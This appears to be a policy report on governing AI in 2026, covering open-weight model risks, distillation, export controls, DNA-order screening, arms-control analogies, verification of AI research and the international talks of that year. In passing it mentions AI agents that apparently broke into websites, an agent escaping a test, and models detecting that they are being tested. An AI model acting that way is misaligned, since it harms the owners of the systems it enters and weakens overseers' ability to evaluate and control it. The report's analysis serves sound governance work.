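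If a model is built without hacking skills, someone who downloads its weights has less to unlock than if it had been trained to refuse, so the protection survives publication better than a filter or a ban on users. Xiaojian Li, who founded the safety company Fangcun AI, considers this approach a good but imperfect balance between cost and effectiveness. Someone with enough computing power can train the missing skills back in. Z.ai made GLM-5.3 much better at hacking than GLM-5.2 by adding later training to the same base model, which shows that the method works for a company. It is less certain that a criminal group could afford it. No published test appears to compare Hy4 or Kimi K3.1 Pro with a version that kept the removed skills.

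In August, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 but delayed releasing the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards and gave selected security partners access. It also offered to scan open-source projects for flaws. Z.ai admitted that it could not control how people changed or used the model once the weights were public, Axios reported.

Two weeks is enough time to make and distribute some urgent fixes, but not to repair the more than 2,400 vulnerabilities that Z.ai says its models had found, most of which were still secret when it announced them. Within about two months, an attacker had used GLM-5.3 and other models against South Korean banks, and Epoch AI's researchers had used GLM-5.3 to break into Firefox. The delay may have prevented some earlier attacks, though nobody can know how many, and it was short compared with the months by which open-weight models trail closed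 ones.

American companies have withheld models for longer. Anthropic let only a few dozen security vendors, technology companies and government bodies test Mythos Preview in April 2026, according to Mondaq's *License To Model* (2026). Mozilla's repairs to Firefox show that this early access was useful. The restriction delayed the spread by at most the time others needed to build a similar model, which was about seven months on the more favourable tests of DeepSeek's model. Vetting also lets a private company decide whose networks get protection first, and a bank in New York had a better chance of early access than a waterworks in Kenya.

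### How capability leaves a closed model

Competitors can copy some of a model's abilities by training on its outputs, even if the developer keeps the weights on its own servers. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude on a large scale. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, but it said the three companies had held more than 16 million exchanges with the model through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That is an average of fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy office worker could produce in a few months, so Anthropic could not rely on per-account limits and had to recognise patterns across thousands of accounts.

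This accusation comes from a competitor, and outsiders cannot check it against Anthropic's logs. The number of exchanges also doesn't measure how much capability the Chinese models gained. Distillation works best on skills that appear in the answers, such as writing code or explaining a proof, and a developer using it still needs its own base model and computing power. Filters on the original model limit what others can copy from it, which may be why Kimi K3 is relatively weak at hacking.

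Distillation weakens any policy that depends on keeping a model closed, but the developer can slow it by demanding proof of identity, watching for coordinated accounts and shortening the answers that reveal the model's reasoning. These measures also make the service worse for honest customers.

### The dispute over restricting open weights

The accusations shifted the debate from security to trade. By the summer of 2026 some American officials were suggesting export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open-weight models in retaliation for distillation, according to Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*. The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said sanctions were "on the table". In July, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations responded with a letter opposing broad restrictions on open models, according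 to an article in Lawfare. Nvidia and Microsoft have a commercial interest in open models, because Nvidia sells chips to people who run their own models and Microsoft rents computers to them.

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI, which sells closed models, made the economic case against open weights, calling them "inherently decelerationist" because they discourage investment in frontier models. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), an article from the International Center for Law & Economics, replies that a free model that trails the frontier doesn't threaten a company whose customers want the best, and that if customers are happy with the free model, the frontier model was not worth its price. This reply is partly persuasive, but a developer has to earn back its training costs before rivals catch up, and a lag of four to seven months leaves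 little time. Neither Ball nor the article says much about whether open weights help attackers.

The strongest security objection to an American ban on open-weight models is that it would not cover Chinese developers, who make most of the best ones. Just Security, a website on law and national security, argues that shutting down American open-weight development probably would not slow China and would push governments, universities and start-ups elsewhere towards Chinese models. American officials could instead forbid domestic companies to host Chinese weights, but that would inconvenience lawful users, and an attacker in another country could still download the same files from another site. If China closed its models too, the objection would be much weaker, but countries that build on foreign weights would face a different problem. *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, from the Washington security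 think tank CNAS, examines what this would mean for AI sovereignty, a country's ability to run AI without depending on a foreign supplier.

Critics also argue that closure hides the spread of models without stopping it. Tech Policy Press' *AI Export Controls Need a Touchup, Not an Overhaul* warns that broad controls may lead companies to move to countries with looser rules and leave officials knowing less about where models go. This concern has some merit. Outsiders could examine GLM-5.2 and run GLM-5.3 against Firefox because the weights were available, and defenders learned from the results what to expect. If Alibaba sold its latest weights privately to a few customers, few outsiders would know who had them.

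But once a model is published, nobody can see most of the people who download and use it. Whether it matters more to study the model or to watch its users depends on the danger. Having the weights helps researchers find out whether a model can design an exploit, while a supplier's logs help investigators catch someone using the model to attack a hospital.

Governments can regulate open models without banning them. Tech Policy Press agrees with the July letter that a ban would be a terrible idea, but sees no reason to exempt developers of open models from duties to test for risks and reduce them. These duties have to apply before developers release the weights. They would also burden an honest developer more than a reckless one, which is a reason to keep them short and specific.

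### What still works after release

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, accepts that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, but argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. Several of the obvious ones do not work. Licence terms affect only people who are willing to follow them. A website can delete the files it hosts, but copies remain elsewhere, as happened with ARTEX. Export rules mostly exempt what is already public, and even without that exemption officials would have nobody to stop.

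Hosting companies can still ask who their customers are and close accounts that continually send attack commands. The November chip rule requires data centres to ask about customers' identities, but only for customers linked to China and certain other countries, and only above about 750 chips. Kimi K3 runs on 20 to 64 chips, so a rule meant to catch people who misuse published models would need a threshold at least ten times lower, and would then cover many ordinary businesses.

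Governments can also restrict chips to slow the development of better models, since each requires another large training run, and to make it more expensive to run thousands of agents at once. They cannot take away the capabilities of models whose weights people already have. Chip restrictions will become less effective as training gets cheaper and as China makes more of its own chips.

The remaining controls apply to an attacker's targets and suppliers. A software company can release fixes sooner, a bank can replace stolen login keys, and a DNA supplier can refuse an order. These measures work whichever AI model an attacker uses, and even if the attacker uses none. A government can require them at home without another country's consent, but it cannot impose them on a DNA supplier abroad or stop a foreign developer from publishing new model weights.

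## International agreements and institutions, and the case for them

A government that wants foreign DNA suppliers to check their orders, or foreign developers to test models before publishing the weights, needs other governments to agree. The argument for seeking such agreements has three premises:

1. The harm that people do with AI can cross borders.
2. One permissive country can undo the controls of all the others.
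3. A country that acts alone pays for its controls but gets too little protection in return.

If all three conditions hold for a particular danger, governments can deal with it properly only by acting together. Good evidence supports the first. Vapor Panda used a free hacking tool against targets in at least 14 countries, and an engineered virus would spread beyond the place where someone released it. The second is true of published weights, which people can copy from any country that allows their release, but not of many defences, since a waterworks that replaces a stolen login key is safer whatever other countries do. The third depends on what a country gives up by going first.

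The second premise describes a weakest-link problem, in which everyone's protection depends on the least protected participant. The economist Jack Hirshleifer illustrated this in 1983 with an island whose residents each build a stretch of sea wall. The sea comes in at the lowest stretch, however high the others are. He contrasted this with "best-shot" problems, where one good contribution protects everybody. A repair to Firefox is close to a best shot, because Mozilla makes it once and users in every country can install it.

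Weakest-link problems are easier to solve by agreement than they look. Suppose, with invented numbers, that screening DNA orders costs each country 1 and that complete screening is worth 5 to each. A country that screens while another refuses loses 1. But once all the others screen, joining brings a net gain of 4, so no country has a reason to cheat, and governments mainly need to be confident that the rest are complying. The incentive is worse under an agreement to withhold model weights, because a developer that publishes while every other keeps its weights closed may attract all the customers who want open weights. The temptation to break the agreement therefore grows as more developers keep it.

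### The tenth supplier

Companies that make DNA to order can compare each request with the sequences of dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. Suppose that ten suppliers serve the world market and nine of them do this. A buyer who picks a supplier at random has a 90 per cent chance of being checked, but one who knows which supplier doesn't check can avoid it by ordering there.

| Suppliers that screen | Chance of checking a random buyer | Chance of checking an informed buyer |
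|---|---|---|
| 5 of 10 | 50% | 0% |
| 9 of 10 | 90% | 0% |
| 10 of 10 | 100% | 100% |

If nine of ten suppliers run checks, a buyer who knows which one doesn't can buy from it, so the checks won't stop informed buyers until the tenth supplier joins. AI makes this worse, because a chatbot may help a buyer find the supplier that doesn't check.

Many buyers will fall between these extremes, not knowing which supplier skips the checks but able to try them one after another. Such a buyer will get through after four or five refusals on average if nobody investigates the refusals. If each refusal has a 20 per cent chance of leading to an investigation that stops the buyer, the buyer still gets through about 45 per cent of the time. If that chance rises to 50 per cent, the buyer gets through about 20 per cent of the time. Suppliers and police can therefore reduce the danger before every supplier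 screens orders, if they share reports of refused orders across borders.

The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry association founded in 2009, has said that its members hold about 80 per cent of the world market. They screen orders voluntarily and bear costs that their competitors avoid. A country can require its laboratories to buy only from suppliers that screen, but customs officers would struggle to spot a small tube of DNA in the post, and an epidemic that began abroad would still arrive. An agreement would also have to cover makers of machines that let laboratories produce DNA themselves, or buyers could use those machines to avoid screening.

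Screening works whether or not the buyer used AI, so it is the clearest case for a worldwide rule on this subject, even though the rule would not regulate AI.

### What earlier agreements control, and who checks

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and five countries that already had them promise to pursue disarmament. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) compare the fissile material in a country's plants with the operators' records and treat missing material as a warning. This method did not detect Iraq's secret enrichment programme, which inspectors uncovered only after the 1991 Gulf War. Governments responded by negotiating a protocol that gives inspectors wider access to undeclared sites.

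The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 bans a class of weapons for every member. It defines them by purpose, so the ban also covers newly invented poisons made for use as weapons. Inspectors visit industrial plants as well as military sites, and by July 2023 they had confirmed the destruction of all the stockpiles that members had declared. A member can also demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member's territory, and the other cannot refuse, but no member has ever used this right (Scher, 2026, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*). Syrian forces used chemical weapons even after Syria joined in 2013.

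The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has a similarly broad ban but no inspectors. The Soviet Union helped write it and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection system, arguing that it would miss cheats while exposing company and defence secrets. Software, like biology, is hard to inspect because harmless and harmful work use the same equipment and can take place in a small room.

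Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, obliges every member of the United Nations to outlaw the acquisition of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons by terrorists and other non-state actors, and to control related materials. The Council imposed these duties without waiting for each country to ratify a treaty. A committee reads governments' reports on what they have done, but it has no inspectors.

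The Budapest Convention on cybercrime, which the Council of Europe opened for signature in 2001, has about 80 parties. They adopt common definitions of computer crimes, preserve evidence for one another and keep a contact point open 24 hours a day. They also agree to punish anyone who distributes a program designed mainly for crime and intends it to be used that way. Authorised security testing is exempt, which would probably cover the release of ARTEX, since it was published for testers. China and Russia never joined. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a broader cybercrime convention, which began as a Russian proposal.

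| Agreement | What it controls | How others find out about violations | What would work for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Fissile material and nuclear plants | Inspectors count material | Inspecting data centres |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Toxic chemicals meant as weapons | Routine and short-notice inspections | Defining a ban by purpose |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Germs and toxins meant as weapons | No inspectors; members can complain to the Security Council | The same ban, which already covers AI-assisted weapons |
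| Resolution 1540 | Access by non-state actors | Governments report on their own laws | A duty on every country to legislate |
| Budapest Convention | Computer crime | Police cooperate on individual cases | Contact points and shared evidence |

Counting material is the arms control method least suited to AI, because a model can be copied without anything going missing from its owner's stock. Defining a ban by purpose would work well, since a list of forbidden programs would be out of date within weeks. The Chemical Weapons Convention also bars members from trading certain chemicals with countries outside it, which gives chemical companies a reason to want their governments to join. An agreement on AI could use access to chips or markets as a similar incentive.

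### What inspectors could check

In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) graded possible controls by whether the technology for them exists. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to be able to halt dangerous AI development, so they have a reason to look for workable methods. They found no technical obstacle to tracking chip shipments, inspecting data centres or having outsiders test models. They gave the lowest grade to chips that report their own location remotely, models that nobody can retrain for dangerous uses, and monitoring of home computers.

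Grading an inspection method only on its technology leaves out politics. Inspectors could already count the chips in a data centre if its owner and government let them in. Learning what the chips are doing without also seeing a company's trade secrets or its customers' files would be harder.

Whether outsiders can detect AI work depends largely on its size. At roughly 400 trillion useful operations a second per chip, a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would occupy about 29,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 100 days. That requires a large building and a large electricity supply. Running an existing model takes far less hardware, and so does much of the research that improves later models. Scher cites an estimate that about half of the algorithmic innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 needed the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips. He considers clusters that small effectively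 undetectable.

| Activity | H100 chips or similar | Prospects of finding it |
|---|---|---|
| Training with 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 100 days | About 29,000 | Good, from power use, buildings and chip sales |
| Running one copy of Kimi K3 | 20 to 64 | Poor, unless a hosting company cooperates |
| Testing many new algorithms | Fewer than 8 | Almost none |

Scher lists 28 ways of checking limits on AI research, including whistleblowers, interviews, code reviews, search warrants and resident auditors. Some have precedents. American regulators have stationed inspectors at every nuclear power plant since 1978, and a programme that rewards people who report financial fraud has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. The people who can advance frontier AI probably number in the thousands or tens of thousands, so a secret project would have to recruit from a fairly small group. But as AI systems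 take over more of this research, such a project could need fewer people who might expose it.

Inspectors can also verify pre-release testing. British and American officials tested Kimi K3 before its weights were public, which shows that governments can examine a rival country's model without a treaty. An inspector can confirm that a developer ran the agreed tests and reported the figures honestly, but can be much less certain that the tests found every dangerous ability, especially if models can detect that they are being tested.

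Once a model's weights are public, no inspector can count the copies or confirm that anyone has deleted them. A promise never to publish a dangerous model is fairly easy to check, because a violation would be obvious within hours, but by then it would be too late to reverse the harm. A government might still contain a private transfer of weights if it found out early, but it probably would not find out.

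### The record up to December 2026

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025 to give all governments a common scientific assessment. The panel first met on 3 March 2026. Its preliminary report, released on 1 July, covered seven areas, including the state of the science, security and human rights, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). The report describes a dilemma in which governments need evidence before they act, but by the time the evidence is clear it may be too late.

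The UN's AI panel can only advise. Tony Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI for a bloc of 134 developing countries, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026) that the panel must protect its scientists from political pressure while keeping governments willing to listen. Yoshua Bengio, one of the panel's two chairs, also led *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so the panel and the report are not fully independent of each other.

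Governments, companies and campaigners discussed regulation at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a two-day meeting that opened in Geneva on 6 July, according to Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026). Ten days later, 29 countries, including Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Kazakhstan and Laos, signed an agreement founding the Shanghai-based World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The permanent organisation is meant to promote cooperation and global governance, but its announced aims don't include limits on models or provision for inspectors. The day after the signing, China's president, Xi Jinping, offered developing countries 5,000 places in AI training courses and seminars, according to InfoCom's *Συμφωνία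 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026).

The Security Council held a briefing on AI on 23 September, which created no obligations. It had discussed AI in 2023 and 2024, but this was its first meeting specifically on the safety of increasingly capable systems, according to *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026). Bengio called for governments to license frontier AI. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, common standards for testing models, better verification and international reporting of serious incidents (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026). The ban would add little by itself, because the Biological Weapons Convention already bans such weapons however people make them, but the other three proposals would fill gaps.

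China and the United States held their first dialogue on AI that month as part of their regular trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). At the end of Xi's visit to Washington on 25 September, the two governments announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The governments did not say which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other, as Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

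The usefulness of the planned US-China AI incident channel depends partly on which incidents would trigger its use. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, expects that an AI agent breaking into websites in either country would be one trigger, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. An incident like the one at Hugging Face would clearly fit Triolo's description but perhaps not Chan's.

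Triolo adds that each government first needs a law or system that makes its companies report incidents. A government can't pass on a warning it hasn't received, and OpenAI took a week to realise that its agents were probably responsible for the Hugging Face attack. A government could also misuse the channel by presenting deliberate espionage as a runaway experiment. The arrangement covers only two countries, so it would not have helped Australia, whose prime minister said in September that an OpenAI agent had entered a government website in June.

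According to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told an American audience on 10 November that the two governments also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. As of early December, there appears to be no published agreement on these methods or on what would trigger use of the incident channel.

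Donald Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI and that "no major military operation" should start without a person's involvement (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). VOA reports that no written statement from the talks includes this understanding. Trump and Xi did put their names to a text with Vladimir Putin declaring that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" (Anews, *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions*, 2026).

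The understanding extends a narrower one from November 2024, in which Xi and Joe Biden affirmed that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The new version covers much more but doesn't define "involved" or "major", so an officer who approves a machine's list of targets in 20 seconds could count as involved. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American research organisation, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendation. Outsiders also couldn't check compliance, because an army can change how much its software does without altering anything an inspector would see.

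The UN and the government of Barbados hosted the last large meeting of the year, a summit on AI safety, in Bridgetown on 23 November. The organisers did not intend to negotiate rules. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technology, said in an interview beforehand that 135 countries had mentioned AI in their speeches to the General Assembly in September, up from close to 50 a year earlier (Goldberg, *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation*). At the summit, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked governments to start discussing a common framework for managing AI risks. Mediafax's *„Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi* reports that he wants the framework within a year, with independent oversight. He leaves office at the end of December, so the work will depend on his successor.

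| Date in 2026 | Result | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| 1 July | UN scientific panel's preliminary report | Advice |
| 6–7 July | Global Dialogue in Geneva | Discussion |
| 16 July | Founding agreement of the Shanghai organisation | Sets up a body; announces no limits on models |
| 23 September | Security Council briefing | None, though the Council can bind all countries by resolution |
| 25 September | US–China dialogue and incident channel | Political commitment |
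| 19 November | US–China understanding on military decisions | Unwritten |
| 23 November | Bridgetown summit | A call for further talks |

None of these obliges a government to stop the spread of any model. There is one binding treaty on AI, which the Council of Europe opened for signature in September 2024, but it concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and excludes national defence.

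### Washington's objection

The most immediate obstacle to a global regulator is that the American government doesn't want one. Trump told the General Assembly in September that he rejects any "globalist scheme" to control AI. According to The Indian Express, his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that governments cannot regulate a technology they don't understand, and that international bodies should help countries build their own expertise.

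Kratsios has a point about expertise, since a ministry without specialists can neither test a model nor judge whether another country has tested one properly. But governments can build expertise at home while agreeing on rules with others. The chemical convention's inspectors developed many of their methods after governments had agreed on the ban. Governments that wait for full understanding also face the dilemma that the UN panel describes.

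The administration is less opposed to international arrangements than its speeches suggest. It agreed to the incident channel with China, and it uses export controls to decide who may use American chips abroad. After the Shenzhen meeting, Trump said that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*). The administration seems to object mainly to institutions that could bind the United States without its consent.

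This position reflects a view that rules would slow American companies and let China catch up. Bessent describes American leadership at the frontier as the best defence against attackers who use Chinese models. Abiri (2025), however, argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that abandoning rules cannot secure a lasting lead, because rivals copy advances too quickly. He cites a gap between American and Chinese systems that shrank from 9 to 2 per cent in 13 months. In his view, each country then ends up with fewer protections and an equally capable rival.

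Later measurements support Abiri's claim that leads in AI are short. But a short lead can still be useful. Mozilla used early access to a frontier model to repair hundreds of flaws before comparable open-weight models appeared. Abiri's claim that good rules help innovation is less certain for AI, because much of the research on this is about environmental rules. His argument is strongest for rules that cause little delay, such as a requirement to report incidents, which would hardly change who leads. A long ban on training might change that.

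The United States has a veto in the Security Council and is home to several of the leading AI developers. For now, it can block binding worldwide rules on AI regardless of their merits, and rules that excluded it would have little effect on the most advanced systems.

### Power in too few hands

If a body could decide who may train or publish advanced models, a government or company that gained control of it could shut out competitors and critics. Some of the proposed checks are also intrusive. Scher lists lie detectors, sting operations and software that monitors researchers' computers, though he says some of his options might turn out to be undesirable. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that their measures would considerably expand governments' international authority over AI, but argue that regulating dangerous systems after release would require even more invasive measures, if it were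 possible at all.

Power is already concentrated without such a body. Guterres warned in Bridgetown that power was moving from governments to a small number of companies and people, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. When Anthropic chooses which defenders may use its strongest model first, countries outside the United States have no say. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the Security Council that laboratories in San Francisco should not make the most important decisions alone. His company would benefit from rules that burden rivals who publish their model weights, so he has a commercial interest in supporting government involvement.

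How much damage an international body could do if someone captured it depends on the powers governments give it. An office that collects incident reports or publishes test methods can do little. A licensing authority could do much more, so it would need to explain its decisions publicly and be subject to an independent court of appeal. A body with weaker powers could begin work much sooner.

### Who loses access

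Many developing countries suspected that rich countries would use safety as an excuse to keep AI for themselves. Renata Dwan, who helped negotiate the UN's Global Digital Compact, told Goldberg that some of them had asked whether safety rules were meant to block their access. They feared a repeat of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which five countries kept their nuclear weapons and the other members agreed not to acquire any. Dwan now sees more agreement that countries need to discuss safety.

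The suspicion is reasonable, because a ban on open weights would do little harm to a country with its own frontier developers but would deprive others of models they can run and adapt independently. Poorer countries are also less able to defend themselves. According to Mediafax, Gill says that high-income countries have about 500 teams to respond to AI incidents, while low-income countries have six. Restrictions without help would leave poorer countries with fewer of AI's benefits and much the same exposure to its risks.

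Governments could combine limits on AI with help in using it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty promises members help with peaceful nuclear technology, though developing countries have often complained about how much they received. The UN says its network for building AI expertise has 27 centres in five regions, and Guterres has proposed a fund to pay for more such work, according to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026). Xi has offered 5,000 training places, which also meet the demand for expertise. KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that he presents the Shanghai organisation as an answer to the developing world's call. If the United States offers only warnings about Chinese models, China will find it easy to recruit members to that organisation.

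### Promises that nobody can check

Critics of arms control often argue that when an agreement cannot be verified, honest countries will obey it while others cheat. The Soviet biological weapons programme, which continued in secret after the country joined the Biological Weapons Convention, supports their argument. Countries could cheat in the same way on an agreement to stop all research on better algorithms, because many experiments need only a few chips in an ordinary office.

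Supporters of a halt reply that imperfect checks still deter people. Scher estimates that if governments made the banned research a crime, the effort going into it would fall to 1 to 10 per cent of its former level. He calls this figure speculative, and it assumes credible enforcement. It also probably fits law-abiding companies better than secret military laboratories, which rival governments would fear most.

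Unverified agreements work better where cheating brings little advantage. Two governments that promise to warn each other about accidents both have an interest in avoiding war, and a false or missing report would make their next talks harder. DNA suppliers are easier to check, because an inspector can place a harmless test order that should trigger an alarm and see whether the company notices. An agreement should therefore be no stricter than its checks can support, unless countries would want to comply anyway.

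### Starting with a few countries

Worldwide negotiations are slow. UN discussions on autonomous weapons began in 2013 and have still not produced a binding treaty. A few governments can move faster, and an agreement between them may be enough for the most advanced models, since most of these come from the United States and China.

Nuclear export controls developed this way. Seven governments began coordinating their rules after India tested a nuclear device in 1974, and 48 now take part. In AI, nine countries and the European Union launched a network of safety institutes in November 2024 to compare test methods. France is trying to build a coalition around its Paris Call for AI Security. Emmanuel Macron said in November that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed it, and he wants to require companies to accept its principles before selling in participating markets.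 That would give companies outside the coalition a reason to comply, much as the chemical trade rules do.

Small groups decide on behalf of countries that have no seat, which adds to the suspicion about access. Their membership can also become outdated because training keeps getting cheaper. A pact between the developers of 2026 would probably not cover everyone able to build the same models in 2030, but it could still delay publication long enough for defenders to prepare.

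Even a deal between two countries may be modest. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks the September summit may have come close to the limit of what the United States and China can currently agree on. According to VOA, he thinks China is close enough to the lead to believe it can catch up, and that this competition complicates any talks on cooperation. He still expects talks to help each side understand the risks.

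### How many countries each task needs

The three premises all hold for DNA-order screening. If nine suppliers screen their orders and a tenth does not, a dangerous order can still be filled, and a resulting epidemic can reach countries where every supplier screens. Every country with a supplier, or with a maker of DNA-printing machines, would therefore have to take part. A Security Council resolution modelled on Resolution 1540 could quickly oblige them to do so if no permanent member objected. Wealthier countries would need to pay for some of the checking.

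Police cooperation against hackers should also include as many countries as possible, because attackers can work from any country that doesn't prosecute them. Partial cooperation still helps, since each additional country that preserves evidence and prosecutes offenders leaves attackers fewer safe places. By contrast, each additional DNA supplier that joins adds little protection against an informed buyer until all of them have joined.

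Only a few countries need to agree on testing frontier models before release, inspecting the largest data centres or sharing warnings about runaway agents. The first two kinds of agreement must include the United States and China. A warning system could start with those two countries but should soon admit others, since an agent that escapes from a test may break into computers in any country. Limits on publishing a model's weights need the consent of every country with a developer able to build that model. Few countries have such developers at the frontier, but more do at each level below it, so an agreement would have to concentrate on new capabilities and exclude those that have already spread.

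A government can, on its own, make software companies deliver security fixes faster, help hospitals practise working without computers, stockpile protective equipment and require its army to get a person's approval before an attack. Some of these measures also benefit other countries (a browser fix, for example, protects users abroad), and all of them remain useful even if other countries refuse to take part.
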